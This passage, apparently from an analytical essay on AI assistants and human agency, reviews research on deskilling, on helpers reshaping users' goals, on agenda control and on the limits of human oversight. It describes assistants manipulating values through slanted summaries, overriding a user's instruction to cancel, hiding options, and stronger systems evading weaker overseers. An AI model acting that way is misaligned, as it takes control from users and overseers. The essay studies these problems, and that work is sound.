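Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-Robot Cooperative Movement Training*, tested a controller of this kind on ten healthy people walking on a treadmill while a robot disturbed one leg. The controller prevented large errors while the participants learned to compensate, then its help faded. They also showed that the robot must reduce its help faster than the person learns, or the person will come to rely on it. Wolbrecht's team used a similar forgetting term with stroke patients and found that it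 kept them putting in effort. These studies show that fading help can maintain effort during training, but they don't show that patients recover better in the long run.

AI assistants could follow the same principle by explaining a method in full at first, then giving hints, and finally only checking the answer. The closest evidence comes from the tutor in Bastani's trial, but it gave only hints throughout and did not withdraw them as students improved. Its students did not do measurably worse on the test than those who practised alone, but they learned no more either. Another possibility is to give people feedback that makes them more aware of how they are thinking. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that such metacognitive feedback makes people offload less to AI assistants.

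Telling people whether they were right may also help. In a study of 289 medical students that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, some received AI advice and learned after each case whether they and the AI had been correct. Later, without AI, they were right on 56% of cases that depended on an unstated rule, compared with 48% for students who had received only the advice. But the correct answer to all of these cases was "positive", so the feedback may only have made students more inclined to give that answer. The students who received feedback did slightly worse on the other cases.

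A cruder remedy is to set aside some tasks for people to do alone. In Park and colleagues' simulations with a highly capable AI, requiring this for one task in five raised average skill by 92%, but only from 0.16 to 0.31 on a scale of 0 to 1. It took two tasks in five to get above 0.5. In the same model, people also kept more skill if the AI often broke down, because they had to practise. Scheduled practice has the same benefit without leaving people unexpectedly without help. American aviation regulators already recommend that pilots fly manually during quieter parts of a flight.

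Fixed schedules waste practice on people who don't need it. In a simulated workflow, Heydari found that assigning human review according to people's and the AI's current skills produced better results than the best fixed schedule, and that a simple priority rule achieved nearly all of the improvement. Using such a rule requires knowing what the person can do without help, so the helper must let her work alone some of the time.

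Gradually withdrawing help can also go against what she wants. Someone who asks an assistant to file her taxes may not want to learn tax law, and an assistant that responds with hints has failed her. She might want to learn to read a contract or decide how to invest, though. The assistant can ask which skills she wants to keep, give her practice in those, and do the rest for her. It should ask early, because someone who has already stopped doing a task may no longer know enough to judge whether it was done well.

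## What remains when the helper also shapes what the person wants?

A person can keep all her skills and still use them for goals that her helper chose. Amina's third assistant put her in roughly this position when it won her over to early retirement with its monthly summaries. She would still pass nearly every test of residual agency described so far.

Whether she retires early depends on her choices, because she has to save for it. She could still open a bakery if she tried, so her individual power is as high as before. Her empowerment is also as high as before, because it doesn't depend on why she acts. An observer could easily tell from events what she was pursuing, so goal revelation is high. She can dismiss the assistant at any time but has no wish to. An assistance game would not expose the problem either, because it treats her preferences as fixed.

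By some measures, the change would even be an improvement. Suppose Amina has a 40% chance of running a successful bakery and a 90% chance of retiring early. An assistant that talks her out of the bakery and into early retirement more than doubles her chance of getting what she wants. A developer who judged assistants by how often people achieve the goals they are pursuing would prefer this assistant to one that raised the bakery's chance of success to 60%.

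### Why following her intentions is not enough

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an AI can do exactly what people intend and still harm them, because dealing with the AI changes what they intend. They say researchers usually model a person's judgement as influencing the AI without being influenced by anything itself. They instead model a loop in which the AI acts on the person's intentions and its actions affect what she intends next.

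Mitelut and colleagues claim that a helper will change people's intentions even if it doesn't seek power. The helper looks for recommendations that the person will approve of. Serving many complicated goals takes a lot of computation, while a few predictable goals are easy to satisfy, so the helper can do better by simplifying her goals than by solving her problems. They call this result necessary, which goes further than their argument supports. The incentive exists only if the helper gains from approval it will receive later, after its recommendations have had time to change her. A helper that tried only to make its current answer as good as possible would gain nothing from changing what she wants next year, though it might do so by accident.

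The person might not notice that the helper has changed what she wants. According to a leading theory in neuroscience, the brain predicts the result of each movement and compares the prediction with what the senses report. When the two match, the person feels that she caused the result. This helps her tell whether she moved her own arm or somebody else moved it, but it doesn't reveal where her reason for moving it came from. Asking people whether they feel in control is therefore a poor way to find out whether a helper has shaped their goals.

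Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the loop with a simulated person who chooses repeatedly among four actions that give equal rewards on average. The value she places on each action drifts at random, and over 10,000 choices she keeps choosing all four at similar rates. The team then adds an AI that recommends whichever action it estimates she values most and raises the value she places on it. The increase is only 1/200 as large as the random drift, but she ends up choosing one action almost every time.

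A rough calculation, not from the paper, shows how such a small nudge can matter. Random pushes in both directions mostly cancel, so 10,000 of them typically add up to no more than about 100 times the size of one push. If 10,000 nudges all go in the same direction, and each is 1/200 the size of a random push, they add up to 50 times the size of one push. The team built the nudge into the simulation, so the result can't show whether real assistants nudge people or how strongly, but it does show that the size of a single influence is a poor guide to its eventual effect.

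As a remedy, the paper gives the helper two separate aims. One is the person's expected approval, and the other is the total value of the goals still open to her, with a penalty for every goal that loses value. The penalty stops the helper from offsetting a lost goal with a large gain in another. Only goals that promote well-being count, so somebody has to decide which goals do. The paper suggests checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

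This would stop Amina's assistant from putting the bakery out of her reach. But in the simulation, the person could always choose the three neglected actions, and only how much she valued them changed. To protect her from that, the helper would need to know which changes in her values are acceptable.

### Counsel or manipulation?

Every useful adviser changes what people want to some extent. Whether people call this counsel or manipulation depends on whether they think it is legitimate. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that nobody has defined the difference sharply enough for a very capable AI to use, and suspects that no such definition exists. In the title, "corrigibility" means an AI's willingness to accept correction, and an "ontology" is a set of basic concepts for describing the world. Byrnes studies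 how to give safe motives to future AI systems that work like a human brain, and he offers no opinion on present language models.

Byrnes starts from the everyday idea of free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the event back to Bob's will and say that he manipulated Ahmed. If Ahmed presses the button for his own reasons, they trace it back to Ahmed's will and stop there. This treats the will as a cause with no causes of its own. But what people want has causes, including hormones, upbringing and conversations, and the better an observer understands these, the less sense it makes to stop at the will. An AI that could model Ahmed in detail would see him as a system that responds predictably to what happens to it. Byrnes expects such an AI to lose the concept of manipulation, because the concept would have no place in its most accurate model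 of people.

Words like "manipulation" and "inspiration" also express disapproval or approval. People who are good at changing others' minds tend to call their own work inspiration or leadership, and Byrnes notes that the famous self-help book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, not "Manipulate People". An AI that sincerely wants not to manipulate anyone could classify its own persuasion in the same flattering way. He imagines an AI that wants to maximize people's pleasure while respecting social norms. It might gradually shift the norms until people accepted a life of drugged bliss, without ever breaking the norms in force at the time.

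Aiming to empower people wouldn't prevent this kind of influence. Jacob Cannell, who favours that aim, concedes in the comments on Byrnes's essay that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to maximise their long-term potential. He thinks any approach to building safe AI will face the same difficulty, and compares it to the one parents face with children.

Several commenters accept that the everyday idea of free will is muddled but deny that manipulation depends on it. One describes deception without mentioning the will: *A* tells *H* something misleading, *H* predictably forms a false belief, and *H* then acts in a way that serves *A*'s preferences rather than *H*'s. This description fits Bob and the button but not Amina's summaries, in which every sentence may be true. It also takes *H*'s preferences as given, when the difficulty is that the helper can change them. Another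 commenter says that counsel helps someone reason more clearly about what is good, while manipulation bypasses or misdirects their reason. On this view, a parent who talks a child out of taking drugs is not manipulating the child. But to apply this view, the AI needs to know what the person would conclude if she reasoned well.

### Candidate definitions

Byrnes reviews several more precise proposed definitions. A good one would rule out slanted summaries but still let an assistant tell Amina something true that changes her mind.

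#### If the AI had done nothing

In *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), Max Harms suggested penalising an AI for making a person's values differ from what they would have been if it had done nothing. He offered this as a stopgap, since it would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that the problem was worse, because plain facts can also change what people want. Harms replied that such facts usually change people's plans, not their values. If the AI tells someone that the shop is shut, she no longer wants to go there, but she wants food as much as before. If it tells her harrowing stories about pigs, she may come to care more about pigs, and that is the kind of change the penalty should prevent. Byrnes then allowed that he might have overstated his point, but he still doesn't know how to give a brain-like AI a motive that depends on such an abstract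 distinction.

The distinction is also harder to draw for Amina than for the shopper. Early retirement could be her plan for getting more rest, or she could have come to want it for itself, and she may not know which. The choice of baseline causes another problem. If advertising would have made her care more about status, the baseline is the Amina who cares about status, and an assistant that talked her out of caring about it would incur the penalty.

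#### Indifference to what she ends up wanting

The AI could instead give Amina relevant information without trying to influence what she ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks this approach fits ordinary intuitions well. It would rule out summaries the AI slanted to change her mind, but not ones it slanted by accident.

Byrnes objects that people will need AI to explain surprising truths to them, especially about the risks of AI itself. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and looks for a better example, and he doubts that an AI could do this without caring what the student ends up believing. Since what people believe affects what they want, such an AI would also be working to change their desires.

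One commenter proposes a compromise in which the AI tries to make sure that people understand the evidence and arguments but has no preference about what they conclude. If someone fully understands an argument and rejects it because of a bias, the AI doesn't try to change their mind. Another commenter would let the AI influence people's beliefs on questions they have asked, as long as the AI doesn't consider what they might do as a result. If it thought they were about to make a mistake, it could openly explain why but could not choose a framing to steer them.

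This seems the most practical of the proposals, because an assistant can check whether Amina understands an argument without checking whether she agrees. But the proposal doesn't determine which arguments she hears. An assistant with a thousand true facts about retirement and a thousand about bakeries has to choose which to mention first, because she will stop listening long before it has mentioned them all.

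#### Limits on impact

An AI designed to avoid large effects might leave a person's goals alone, because changing them has large effects later. It might also withhold the news that her bank is about to fail, for the same reason, and Byrnes concludes that such limits can't separate good influence from bad. A limit on single actions can also miss bad influence that builds up gradually. It would have permitted all 10,000 nudges in the simulation by Mitelut's team, because each was tiny. A limit on the total change works better. When the team capped how far the AI could shift the value of any action, the simulated person kept using a wider range of actions. That cap would also have stopped the AI from persuading her of something important and true.

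#### What she would conclude on reflection

An influence on Amina might count as counsel if it moves her towards what she would conclude with unlimited time and ideal conditions for thinking, and as manipulation if it moves her away from that conclusion. This definition would allow the news about the bank and even a moral argument about pigs, provided she would have accepted it on reflection.

Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but has several doubts. Someone who reflected for an unlimited time might go mad, and many people might never arrive at true beliefs. An AI that served a person's final conclusions might also refuse correction from that person today. He also doesn't know how to train an AI to have this aim. A commenter goes further and argues that people are bundles of contradictory desires, so reflection would not lead them to a single conclusion.

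#### Letting her draw the line

People could still tell the AI what they regard as manipulation, even without a general definition. One commenter points to therapy and coaching as clear cases of influence that isn't manipulation, since people consent to being changed by them. Another replies that many clients later feel their coach manipulated them. When these clients consented, they were predicting that they would be glad of the changes, not agreeing to whatever the coach might do.

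Two participants consider an AI that is slightly too fond of pink ponies. One would instruct it to avoid anything she considers manipulation and to tell her about borderline cases. It would then have to tell her that it kept describing futures with ponies attractively, and she could tell it to stop. If an honest AI persuades her to accept a few more ponies, she probably likes them. The other participant fears that the AI would find methods that the first would reject if she considered them now, but would accept once they had begun to influence her.

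These two disagree about whether Amina's present or future self should judge. Her future self is a poor judge of brainwashing, because a thoroughly brainwashed person is glad it happened. Her present self can't know everything she will learn, and if her present standards were final, nobody could help her improve them. Byrnes sees a related risk in training an AI on human judgements of what is manipulative, since the AI could gradually change those judgements as well.

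### Do minds already solve this?

Byrnes cites John Wentworth for the idea that some fuzzy concepts have an exact definition yet to be found, and Wentworth thinks this may be one of them. He suggests that a general intelligence splits a problem into subgoals and passes each to another copy of the same problem-solving process. A copy could often achieve its subgoal faster by overwriting another copy's subgoal with its own, so that both worked on it. If the copies did this freely, the system would never finish anything complicated. Any mind built this way must therefore have some means of stopping its parts from manipulating one another, and different minds may tend to arrive at the same one. Wentworth admits that the argument is "frustratingly non-constructive", since it suggests that a solution exists without describing it.

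Byrnes answers with the example of a man who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry his wool sweater. While part of his mind is busy with drying, his wish to look nice stays active in the background and counts against any plan that would shrink the sweater. Wentworth replies that the realistic danger is that drying takes over the man's attention, since people often become absorbed in a subgoal and forget its purpose. Another commenter observes that a hungry person will set a reminder to buy food but won't consider making himself vomit so that he gets hungrier and buys more. Something limits how he is willing to influence his later self, and understanding that limit might help AI designers.

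Even if Wentworth is right, the solution may not carry over to a helper and a person. The parts of a mind serve a larger purpose, which can settle conflicts between them. Amina and her assistant have no such purpose apart from what she wants, and the assistant may change that. Byrnes similarly contrasts people with AI systems that guard their own goals. An AI with the goal of making paperclips can treat any change to that goal as a loss, whereas people are still finding out what they want and would like to do that well. A rule that simply protected Amina's current goal would also prevent her from changing her own mind about the bakery.

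### What she would decide in other histories

Vladimir Nesov holds that a person does not lose her agency just because something predicts her. In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, he offers a way to tell which decisions are hers, starting with the example of a computer program. A machine that runs the program has to follow its code, or it is running something else, so the outside world can affect the result only where the code allows it to. People lack this protection because different events would lead the same person to very different lives, and a superintelligence might alter her at a fundamental level.

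Nesov's remedy is to consider every life she could have led under every possible influence. Each life depends partly on luck and other people, but the whole collection depends only on her. He then sets aside the lives in which something rewrites her brain, and suggests that some of the remaining ones might contain no superintelligent AI or extremely skilled swindlers. Her legitimate decisions are the ones that emerge from these remaining lives taken together.

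On this account, Amina's wish to retire early is her own if she comes to it in most histories without the assistant, even though the summaries prompted it in real life. If she comes to it only when she reads the summaries, the wish is the assistant's doing. Her decisions can have causes, as every decision in every history does, provided none of those causes overpowered her. The account also gives her a permanent role, because too much help from a superintelligence would make a history illegitimate. The superintelligence therefore can't learn what she would decide without working through her own decisions, even if only in its imagination.

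A commenter on Byrnes's essay describes a more concrete scheme of this kind from the Alignment Research Center, but warns that he may have misunderstood it. The AI considers the person's future selves that would result from each action it could take, and it takes an action only if those selves would on the whole approve. Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. The future selves who had seen it would approve of the AI showing it, but most of the person's future selves would not have seen it and would be horrified, so the AI doesn't show it.

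The same commenter's next example shows that the scheme doesn't settle how much weight each possible self should get. Suppose some experience would make a person care more about cats, relative to dogs, and nothing would move her the other way. If the selves who have the experience count as much as those who never do, she should end up halfway between the views she would hold with and without it. But if arranging the experience would take an elaborate effort, that is a reason to give the selves who have it less weight, and if shielding her from it would take such an effort, that is a reason to give them more.

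Nesov thinks the person in the histories should mostly decide which histories are legitimate and how to combine them. He expects the result to be "some sort of fixpoint", meaning a set of answers that confirms itself. There could be several such sets. For example, the Aminas who grew up in a strict religious community might accept only histories like their own, and the Aminas who left it might reject all such histories. Nesov doesn't say what to do if the actual Amina hears all this and disagrees with the others' verdict.

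Nesov and Byrnes contradict each other less than they first seem to. Nesov claims there is a fact about which decisions are a person's own, while Byrnes wants something an engineer could build into an AI's motives. But to know which histories to exclude, an AI would have to recognise overpowering influence, which is close to the concept of manipulation that Byrnes could not define.

### Signs of influence in today's assistants

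*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such influence in 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Sharma and colleagues regard a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead her about the wildlife there, pressure her into ranking the economy above it, or draft a public comment that misstates her view.

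Transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, so the team mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was rarer, but still appeared in more than 0.01%. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

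Users nearly always invited the influence. In the conversations that raised concerns about value judgements, they repeatedly asked questions such as whether they were in the wrong, and seldom disputed the answers. Some of these exchanges may have been ordinary good advice, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to someone isn't necessarily disempowering.

The team also searched for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people had apparently adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018%, people had acted against their values. Some in the second group had sent messages that the AI drafted and regretted it at once. The team found no cases in this sample of actual harm to value judgements, the kind closest to Amina's case. But it could detect such harm only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone who doesn't notice that her values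 have changed won't do that.

User ratings are not a reliable warning either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false. The share was below average only where users seemed to have made value judgements or taken actions that went against their own values, and many of these users had expressed regret. Training an assistant on such ratings could therefore encourage disempowering answers. The team also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers.

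*When History Overrides Intent* reports a more direct kind of interference, in an experiment with 360 people. Participants asked an assistant for a letter cancelling something, but in one version the assistant relied on its earlier conversations with the user and wrote a letter suspending it instead. Of those who received this letter, 75% sent it, including 11 who said at the end that they still wanted to cancel. The other senders no longer said they intended to cancel, so the letter may have changed what they wanted as well as what they did. Participants had little at stake, though, because the experiment supplied both the conversation history and the instruction to cancel.

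HumanAgencyBench, built by Sturgeon and colleagues, tests assistants on six behaviours. Each model receives 500 simulated messages per behaviour and loses marks for responses that fail to support the user's agency. The table shows the results for 25 models.

| Behaviour | What a good response does | Average score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24% | Under 10% for 12 older models, 62% to 81% for four of the newest |
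| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts the user's unusual value | 42% | Anthropic 25%, Meta 56% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim without being asked | 40% | xAI highest, at 51% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39% | xAI 18%, Anthropic 60% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 34% | Claude 4.1 Opus highest, at 62% |
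| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become a partner or adviser | 33% | Claude 4 Sonnet 13%, Claude 3.5 Haiku 94% |

No developer's models did well on every measure. Anthropic's supported agency most overall but came last on avoiding value manipulation. More capable models did not always score better. Anthropic's scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90% with Claude 3.5 to between 12% and 24% with Claude 4. The newest models tested, including GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, are from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the assistants people use now.

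The test for value manipulation also relies on a debatable judgement about what counts as advice. Its simulated users care a lot about something odd, such as palindromes, and must choose between that and an ordinary benefit such as money. A model loses marks if it steers the user towards the money. But a good friend might ask someone whether she really wants to turn down a better salary for a palindrome. The low scores show that models push people towards conventional values, but some of that pushing might be good advice.

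Both studies rely on AI models as raters. Sharma and colleagues had Claude models rate conversations with Claude. In a check, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels. OpenAI's o3 scored the responses in HumanAgencyBench. When Sturgeon's team had 468 people rate 900 of them, o3 agreed moderately well with the average person, and better than individual people agreed with one another.

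Neither study follows people over time. Sharma's team analysed each conversation separately, and the simulated users in HumanAgencyBench send only one message, so both would miss a slow change like the one in Mitelut's simulation. A trial could look for such a change by randomly assigning similar people to different assistants and asking them a year later what they want, a crude version of Nesov's collection of histories with real people. If researchers could guess from people's goals which assistant they had used, the assistants would have shaped those goals. The researchers could then tell each group what the other groups had heard. If the groups' goals moved closer together, the assistants had probably influenced people by leaving things out.

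## Can the less capable person keep control of the helper?

Suppose Amina's goals are her own and she may overrule or dismiss her assistant whenever she likes. She still has to know when to do so, which is hard because the assistant knows far more than she does about nearly everything it proposes. Economists studied this problem in firms long before AI assistants existed.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

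*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and they often approve whatever their divisions propose.

In the paper's model, a principal and an agent look for a project worth doing. With probability *E*, the principal learns what the possible projects are worth, and the agent learns this with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, and she accepts it because some projects are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

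Suppose Amina is the principal, with *E* = 0.2, and her assistant is the agent, with *e* = 0.95. Amina has formal authority in every case, but she decides in 20% of them. The assistant decides in 76% (0.8 × 0.95), and nothing happens in the remaining 4%.

Let *α* (alpha) be the fraction of her best possible payoff that Amina gets, on average, when the assistant chooses. If *α* is 0.9, she gets 88% of the best possible result, compared with 20% if she had no assistant. But she then has little reason to inform herself, because doing so would raise her payoff by only 14.5% of the best result (1 − *αe*), or by 2% if *α* and *e* were both 0.99. A person with an excellent helper may therefore have good reasons to stop checking its proposals, and real authority passes to the helper without anyone taking it from her. Aghion and Tirole add that superiors lose control when they have too many decisions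 to look into, or too little time for each. An assistant that works quickly on hundreds of small tasks creates both problems.

Their main argument for giving up formal authority is that doing so encourages initiative, since an employee who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. This matters less for an assistant that has no career or comforts of its own to pursue, so Amina can probably keep the right to overrule it without reducing its effort.

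Another result is more worrying. A subordinate can often make it easier for his superior to investigate, but he gains from this only if *β* (beta) is greater than *e*. Here *β* is the fraction of his own best payoff that he gets when she chooses, and *e* is the probability that he is informed. If he is informed 95% of the time, even a small difference in goals gives him a reason not to help her investigate. The more capable the helper, the more closely its goals have to match the person's before it has a reason to help her check its work.

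A person who knows very little can still use a veto well if she can verify evidence. Suppose one of three serious proposals would harm her and she can't tell which. She can refuse to approve anything until the helper proves that its proposal is not the harmful one. She doesn't need to understand anything else about the proposal. This doesn't work if the helper can only assert that its proposal is not the harmful one.

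### What does a yes or no carry?

The bits used earlier to measure steering capacity also give an upper limit on how much a person can influence events by approving or rejecting a helper's proposals.

| What the person does | Most information in one answer |
|---|---|
| Approves 99% of proposals | 0.08 bits |
| Approves 90% of proposals | 0.47 bits |
| Approves 50% of proposals | 1 bit |
| Chooses freely among eight equally likely options | 3 bits |

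These are maximums because an answer may have no effect, for example if the helper responds to a rejection by resubmitting the same plan in different words. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode* that users of its programming agent approve 93% of the agent's permission requests, which limits each answer to about 0.37 bits.

The number of bits doesn't show whether the answers were good. Random answers can carry a full bit each, as with the inspector who tossed a coin instead of using her machine. Someone who approves 99 proposals in 100 may have read them all and stopped the one that would have ruined her, or she may have rejected one by accident. Bits also don't measure importance, since seven decisions by someone who approves 90% of proposals can carry more information than a choice among eight careers. To find out whether a person's veto protects her, an evaluator has to know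 which proposals she should have rejected, perhaps by planting some bad ones.

A veto also lets someone else write the proposal. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed local referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept it or fall back on a level fixed by law. The same reasoning applies to one person. Suppose Amina wants to spend $10,000 renovating her flat, and dislikes going over that figure as much as falling short of it by the same amount. If the only alternative is no renovation, she will accept any plan up to $20,000. If the alternative is an $8,000 renovation, she will accept no more than $12,000.

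An assistant could propose the $20,000 plan without any bad motive. Romer and Rosenthal's typical official is someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that the community needs more of what he provides. His power depends on voters having no rival proposals to choose from, and it grows as the fallback gets worse. Romer and Rosenthal even find that letting officials raise some tax without a vote can leave a large majority of voters better off, because the officials can then no longer threaten them with having no service at all.

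In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) say an AI system has agenda control when it shapes which alternatives reach the people who decide. Boudreaux told RAND that this control would be practically invisible, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out. Amina can tell that $20,000 is a lot of money, but she doesn't know that a builder would have done the work for $10,000.

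### Which decisions is it reasonable to hand over?

If Amina can't supervise everything, she has to decide what to delegate without supervision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is rational for someone who is unsure what the helper believes and wants. The answer depends heavily on whether she hands over every decision or only certain kinds.

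Handing over every possible decision requires what the paper calls total trust, even if the helper shares her values. Whenever she learns that the helper expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must expect it to be at least *t* as well:

E[*X* | the helper expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*

If this fails for even one quantity, there is some decision she would do better to make herself. When values can differ too, the condition is stricter. For any two actions, if she would prefer one after learning exactly what the helper believes and wants, the helper must prefer it too. This condition would rarely hold even between spouses, and is less likely still to hold between a person and a machine.

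Limited delegation requires much less. Suppose a woman thinks a forecaster is too cautious. When he puts the chance of rain at 60%, she is sure it will rain, and when he says 40%, she is sure it won't. She disagrees with both figures and would sometimes want to overrule him after hearing them. But if she has to choose before hearing his forecast, she does at least as well by letting him handle any simple bet on rain as by betting herself without that information.

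Whether a helper's knowledge makes up for a difference in values depends on the payoffs and probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to be worth −5, 3 or 8 to her. Deciding alone, she would always open it and get 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before he decides. If he shared her values, letting him decide would raise her average to about 2.33. But Bob's payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher than hers or 3 lower, with equal chances, so he sometimes opens it when she wouldn't want him to and sometimes leaves it shut when she would want it opened. Letting him decide gives her an average of about 1.92, which is less than the 2 she gets alone, so she should keep the decision.

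In another example, the box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, so Alice would leave it shut. Bob weighs gains and losses differently from her, but he can again rule out one amount. If he leaves the box shut when he is undecided, his choices earn her about $23 on average. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate even if she pays him a $50 fee, but that fee is larger than the gain. With a $10 fee, the example would show, as they intend, that she can benefit from a helper whose values differ from her own.

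The options available to the helper also matter. If Bob's worst option were better for Alice than her own best option, she would gain even if he were trying to harm her. But a wider range of options can also include much worse ones, so a helper that manages a savings account well may be dangerous with a power of attorney.

For Amina, this is a reason to delegate by category, such as insurance and routine bills, and to add categories as she learns how well the assistant performs. Someone has to decide which category a new decision belongs to. If the assistant does this, it can change which decisions it makes without breaking a rule, so she should keep unclear cases for herself.

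### Power that the helper doesn't use

A helper with access to everything Amina owns may leave every decision to her out of respect. In *Republicanism*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (1997) argues that this would not make her free. He defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices, whether or not one uses it. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order. The slave does as he pleases, but only because his master lets him, and he has good reason to watch his master's moods.

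Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, if the master will almost certainly never interfere, the slave has lost very little freedom. Pettit answers that people could then make themselves freer by flattering the powerful, which seems wrong. His answer is weaker when the helper doesn't respond to flattery and people have thoroughly tested its policy. But Amina also depends on everyone who can change that policy. An update from the developer could change her assistant's behavior overnight, and her good relations with the old version would not protect her.

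Pettit thinks a state with effective laws, courts and elections can interfere with people without dominating them, because they can force it to follow their interests. Enforceable limits on a helper would likewise remove the domination wherever those limits apply. For example, a bank that must get Amina's signature before it sells her flat doesn't threaten her ownership, however much it knows about property.

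It is hard to find someone who can enforce limits on the helper. Thomas Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that any group strong enough to restrain the powerful could also interfere with an individual at will. If the helper is more capable than any court, the enforcer may instead be too weak. It is then safer to withhold a power from the helper than to punish its misuse. However, an assistant that has no means of selling a person's flat may still manipulate her into selling it.

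The same argument applies to Yudkowsky's imagined superintelligence, which sets up better rules and then holds back. If it could return and change the rules whenever it liked, everyone would live by its permission. On Pettit's view, they would be free of it only if it gave up the ability to return or someone could stop it.

### What do people and helpers do in practice?

As people gain experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, they seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic (2026) found that new users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't show whether the interruptions came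 at the right moments.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 249,834 conversations from Claude's ordinary chat service. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI worked largely alone in 18.2%. That share was 58.7% for slide presentations and 4.9% for personal medical guidance. People used the AI's output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and 13% of those with the highest stakes.

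Something slowed or blocked the user in 49.7% of conversations, and in 78.7% of these the user took active steps to fix it. Users who challenged the AI's reasoning had a productive outcome 81.5% of the time.

One result is less encouraging. The share of conversations in which people substantially reworked the output rose to 60% for consequential tasks but fell to 52% for the most serious ones, such as legal contracts, where more people only asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues warn that oversight may weaken where it matters most. People may also have been trying to understand a document before relying on it, which is sensible.

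An AI model labelled the conversations, but the researchers decided which kinds of response to trouble counted as active. They refined each labelling instruction until the model agreed with them on ten sample conversations, which is a small test and not an independent one. The data also exclude Anthropic's agent products, which act with less supervision than a chat assistant does. A person who leads a conversation may still be choosing among options the AI wrote.

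*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports an experiment on answering questions about videos, in which 56 people, mostly computing students, said how they would use the AI on a similar task. They chose to use it and check its output in 58.7% of 392 trials, to reject its help in 29.1%, and to delegate fully in the rest. Even when they gave the AI the highest trust rating, most still chose to check. But the odds of choosing to delegate more rose by about 22% with each successive task, after controlling for trust. Some participants saw the videos in a fixed order, which may explain part of the rise. Participants also only said what they would do, and saying they would check takes less effort than checking.

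#### When the helper divides the work

A capable helper may also decide how much the person does. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 480 games played in small mazes. An AI model and a person each controlled one figure, and the team finished when either figure reached the exit. On every turn, the model could move its own figure or give the person the move, with or without recommending a direction.

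When the person's figure was two steps closer to the exit, the three strongest models gave the person the first move in 77.5% to 82.5% of games. When the distances were equal or the model was closer, they did so in at most 5%. A fourth model, which could solve only 22% of the mazes alone, often involved the person, but no more often when the person was well placed. A helper that consults the person often may therefore be less competent than one that rarely does.

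In ties, where either figure could have reached the exit in the same number of moves, the strong models almost always moved their own. Their instructions asked only for the fewest turns, so they had no reason to value the person's participation. No model ever gave the person the first move without a recommendation, which made some sense because the model saw the whole maze and the person saw only the nearby squares. The four human players were authors of the paper, and the mazes were tiny, so the results show what these models do in this game but little about people in general.

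#### Overseeing something stronger

Supervision gets harder as the gap in ability widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, using games in which a weaker AI system tries to oversee a stronger one. They rated ability with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. They estimated that at a 400-point gap, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% when the overseer looked for hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a war game. These estimates allow for a chain of overseers, each checking a somewhat stronger system, and the success rates fall further as the gap grows.

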